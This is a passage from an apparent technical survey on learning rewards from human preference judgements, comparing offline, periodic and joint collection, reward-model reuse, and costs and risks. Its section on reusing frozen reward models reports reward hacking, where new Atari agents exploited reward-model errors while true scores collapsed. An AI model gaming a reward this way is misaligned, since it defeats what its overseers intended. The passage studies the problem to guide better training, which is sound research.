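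In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) prove that direct training on fixed data comes close to a good target policy under three main conditions. The data must cover the responses that the target policy would write, the set of possible policies must include the target, and the loss must curve sharply enough around its minimum. IPO's squared loss has better curvature than DPO's logistic loss, and it performed better in their summarisation test. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves an offline guarantee that also depends on coverage, for a policy based directly on the best estimate from the data. Earlier methods needed pessimistic estimates for poorly covered responses, which take much more computation.

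*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a theorem by Song and colleagues showing that offline contrastive methods such as DPO need data that cover all possible responses, while methods that sample from the current policy need only partial coverage. Training a policy against a frozen reward model can therefore work with a narrower dataset than DPO needs, but the reward model's scores are still unreliable for responses outside that dataset.

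### How many judgements each needs

The theory so far has kept the judgements fixed. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, let new ones arrive. Let $C$ measure how badly a policy's responses can cover those of the target policy, for policies up to a given distance away. If every comparison concerns responses from the starting model, a learner can need about

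$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons to reduce its error to $\varepsilon$. A learner that repeats DPO on fresh comparisons of its own responses needs about

$$C\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.1$, these come to $100C$ and $2.3C$, leaving out constants. Each batch moves the policy closer to the target, so its next responses reveal more about the remaining errors. The logarithmic rate describes only how quickly the policy approaches a limit set by noise in people's choices, since $n$ choices can't determine a reward much more precisely than $1/\sqrt n$.

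Joint learning reduces the number of comparisons needed only after the first batch, which must itself contain about $C$ comparisons. If the starting model almost never writes a good response, $C$ is enormous, and collecting fresh comparisons later does not make the first batch smaller. Kim and colleagues show that software can instead choose pairs of responses before training that together reveal every aspect of the reward, rather than relying on what the starting model tends to write. With this design, two rounds are enough and the number of comparisons needed no longer depends on $C$. All these results assume Bradley–Terry choices, a simple form of policy and a target that the policy can represent exactly.

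The tenfold reduction in human judgements that Asghari and colleagues measured in 2026 also suggests this, though it came from several changes made together. On some tasks, there is little room to reduce the number of judgements. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, for example, policies trained offline did about equally well with 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 judgements.

### Learning from recordings alone

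Some projects can't let a policy generate any new behaviour. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car company, which can't put an unsafe controller on the road to collect data and has to learn from logs of human driving. The result depends on whether the logs cover what a good policy would do. If the logs omit this behaviour entirely, no method can improve without further assumptions.

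Shin showed how much a policy can learn without acting during training. The reward model learned from comparisons of stored segments and then scored every recorded step, and the policy trained on those scores.

The policy can still learn behaviour that nobody recorded. In an open maze, the recordings showed an agent moving between random points, and none contained a full lap. By comparing short segments, a person could teach the agent to circle the maze anticlockwise indefinitely. The algorithm joined parts of different recordings into a new route. In another maze, the agent learned from 25 chosen queries to avoid a forbidden area by taking a longer route to its goal.

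Shin also used random 200-step recordings of a cart with a pole attached. The pole was upright with the cart in view for an average of 23 steps in the recordings and 111 under the trained policy. Anticlockwise swinging rose from 72 steps to 190, and clockwise swinging from 71 to 128. The recordings contained pieces of each behaviour but no sustained examples. If they had lacked a necessary action, comparisons could not have supplied it.

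In the simplest maze, just ten queries, five random and five chosen, achieved 93.5% of the improvement over a random policy obtained with the true reward. A program answered these queries. In a pilot study with human teachers, all six people successfully taught the circling behaviour.

Before these tests, Shin checked whether standard offline benchmarks need a learned reward by replacing every reward with zero or the dataset's average. The table shows returns from advantage-weighted regression on four of the 17 datasets.

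| Recordings | True reward | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium quality | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Cheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| Cheetah, random | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

On the first two datasets, a meaningless reward worked nearly as well as the true one, or better. This algorithm copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to higher rewards. If all rewards are zero, it copies every action equally, which is enough when the recordings already show good behaviour. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a broader explanation. Offline algorithms can learn the right behaviour from a wrong reward because they tend to keep a policy within the situations in their data, and people tend to collect data that favour good behaviour.

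High scores on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a method has learned what people want. Shin recommends using random recordings or recordings of many different tasks, where performance depends more on the reward. In the medium maze, for example, a policy trained with a meaningless reward did worse than one that moved at random.

### Can another policy use the reward?

Researchers may want to reuse a reward model, perhaps to train a larger network or to try a better algorithm. The usual test of whether it can be reused is relearning, which means freezing the reward model and training a new policy on it from scratch. Offline reward learning includes this test automatically, because its policy always trains on a frozen reward model. In joint learning, the policy can succeed even if the final reward model would fail the test.

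Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games using demonstrations and 6,800 simulated comparisons. For each game, they then froze the reward model from the most successful run and used it to train new agents. Although the new agents had a trained reward model from the start, they never did significantly better than the original ones. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. They found behaviour that the reward model scored very highly, while their actual game scores collapsed.

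During joint learning, similar exploits appeared only temporarily. When an exploit became common, it showed up in the clips, the judge marked it down and the reward model changed. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped. This is good evidence for continuing to collect judgements, at least when the judge recognises every exploit. It also shows that a reward model can seem accurate because new judgements keep correcting it.

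McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied what makes relearning fail. They trained a simulated Cheetah jointly with a reward model, using SAC and simulated comparisons. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied total policy training from 1 million to 8 million steps, which changed how much the policy trained between rounds of queries. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new policies on each frozen reward.

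More practice improved the original policy but made the new ones worse. With 8 million steps, the policy became good early, so nearly all the clips showed good running. With 1 million, the clips ranged from poor to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model from the 8-million-step run learned to distinguish good running from slightly better running but learned little about how to get from flailing to running. The original policy no longer needed that guidance because it had passed that stage under earlier versions of the reward, but a new policy starts out flailing and still needs it.

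Their second experiment used a small gridworld with two rooms joined by a doorway, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original policies mostly stayed inside, so the comparisons contained little about the outer room, and a single reward network sometimes gave a square there a very high score by accident. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to zero reward. When the researchers averaged five networks, which shrinks these accidental extremes, every new policy did at least as well as the original one. The original policies performed about the same with one network or five, so testing only those policies would not have revealed the difference.

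These experiments are small. The amount of policy training had no clear effect in the gridworlds, and the ensemble result comes from one very simple environment. Ibarz and colleagues saw failures in much harder games, but not necessarily for the same reason. Relearning can also go well, as it did for Metcalf and colleagues on the Quadruped.

McKinney and colleagues argue that a system whose reward can't train a new policy has really learned a policy rather than a reward, and that the reward model was a useful tool for training it. This makes little practical difference if the aim is one working policy in one environment, because the team can throw the reward model away. It matters when someone describes the reward model as a record of what people want, or plans to train a stronger agent on it. A stronger agent will search more thoroughly for the reward model's mistakes in places that the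 first agent never visited.

A reward model can be partly reusable. One that scores only competent behaviour correctly, for example, could still improve another competent policy. Offline reward learning doesn't necessarily produce a more reusable reward. The reward learned from early Pong play failed with the first policy that trained on it. A reusable reward probably needs comparisons that include poor, middling and good behaviour. Keeping old comparisons should help joint learning cover that range, but Ibarz and colleagues kept all of theirs and still saw relearning fail.

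### Cost and risk

Lambert writes that preference data is complicated and expensive to collect, and that the best data concerns the current model's output. Joint learning gets such data by collecting preferences as the model trains, which makes collection more complicated and expensive.

Delay is the most obvious cost. Ziegler and colleagues decided in advance how many labels they needed at each point. With $N_0$ labels before training and $N$ in total, the number due after a fraction $x$ of the run was

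$$N_0+(N-N_0)\big(1-(1-x)^2\big),$$

so three quarters of the later labels were due by the halfway point. If too few had arrived, policy training stopped and waited. To keep the labellers busy, the system also kept at least 1,000 queries outstanding, so even "online" answers often concerned a slightly older policy.

Joint learning software is harder to build and debug than offline software. Data collection, reward training and policy training all run together, and a fault in any of them breaks the whole system. Ziegler and colleagues could often find a fault only by switching temporarily to offline training. They expected that collecting data in batches would let them work on the reward model alone. They also cite earlier work on simulated dialogue in which batched and online training performed similarly.

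A fixed set of judgements is easier to audit. Reviewers can look for careless workers, relabel doubtful pairs and test the reward model before any policy trains on it. In joint learning, a bad judgement may change the policy, and therefore the later queries, before anyone notices. Removing the judgement from the dataset doesn't undo those effects.

Repeating an experiment also takes less human labelling with fixed data. Ten algorithms can train on the same 60,000 judgements, but a joint run with a new random seed produces different behaviour, so people have to answer new queries. This is one reason the human results for joint learning often come from a single run.

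Exploration can be dangerous for physical robots and for systems that serve the public. A robot can injure someone while it practises, whereas a language model's bad response during training does no direct harm if only a paid judge sees it. Training on recordings avoids these dangers during learning, but it doesn't show that the finished policy is safe, because the policy isn't tested in the real world until it starts to act. If the reward model is trained offline and frozen but the policy still practises in the real world, the dangers remain.

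Periodic collection avoids many of these drawbacks, and the experiments on fresh responses suggest that constant updating is often unnecessary. Periodic collection also makes sense when people need time to judge well. The table lists the conditions that favour each approach.

| Condition | Approach it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The policy starts out incompetent and will soon reach situations nobody has judged | Joint learning | Early judgements miss what matters later, as in Pong |
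| Judgements are scarce but arrive quickly | Joint learning | Each answer can correct the policy's current mistakes |
| The policy keeps finding exploits that people can recognise | Joint learning, or periodic collection with short rounds | New judgements lower the exploit's score |
| Judges need training, or reviewers must check the labels first | Periodic collection | There is time for quality control, and later rounds still show newer behaviour |
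| The starting model is already good and only a small change is needed | Offline reward learning | A drift penalty can keep the policy where the reward model is reliable |
| Practice is dangerous, but varied recordings exist | Offline reward learning, with the policy also trained on recordings | Nobody has to run an unfinished policy |
| Researchers want to compare algorithms or repeat a run | Offline reward learning | Every run can use the same judgements |
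| Other policies will train on the reward | Any approach that collects judgements of poor, middling and good behaviour | A new policy passes through all three, and relearning can test the result |
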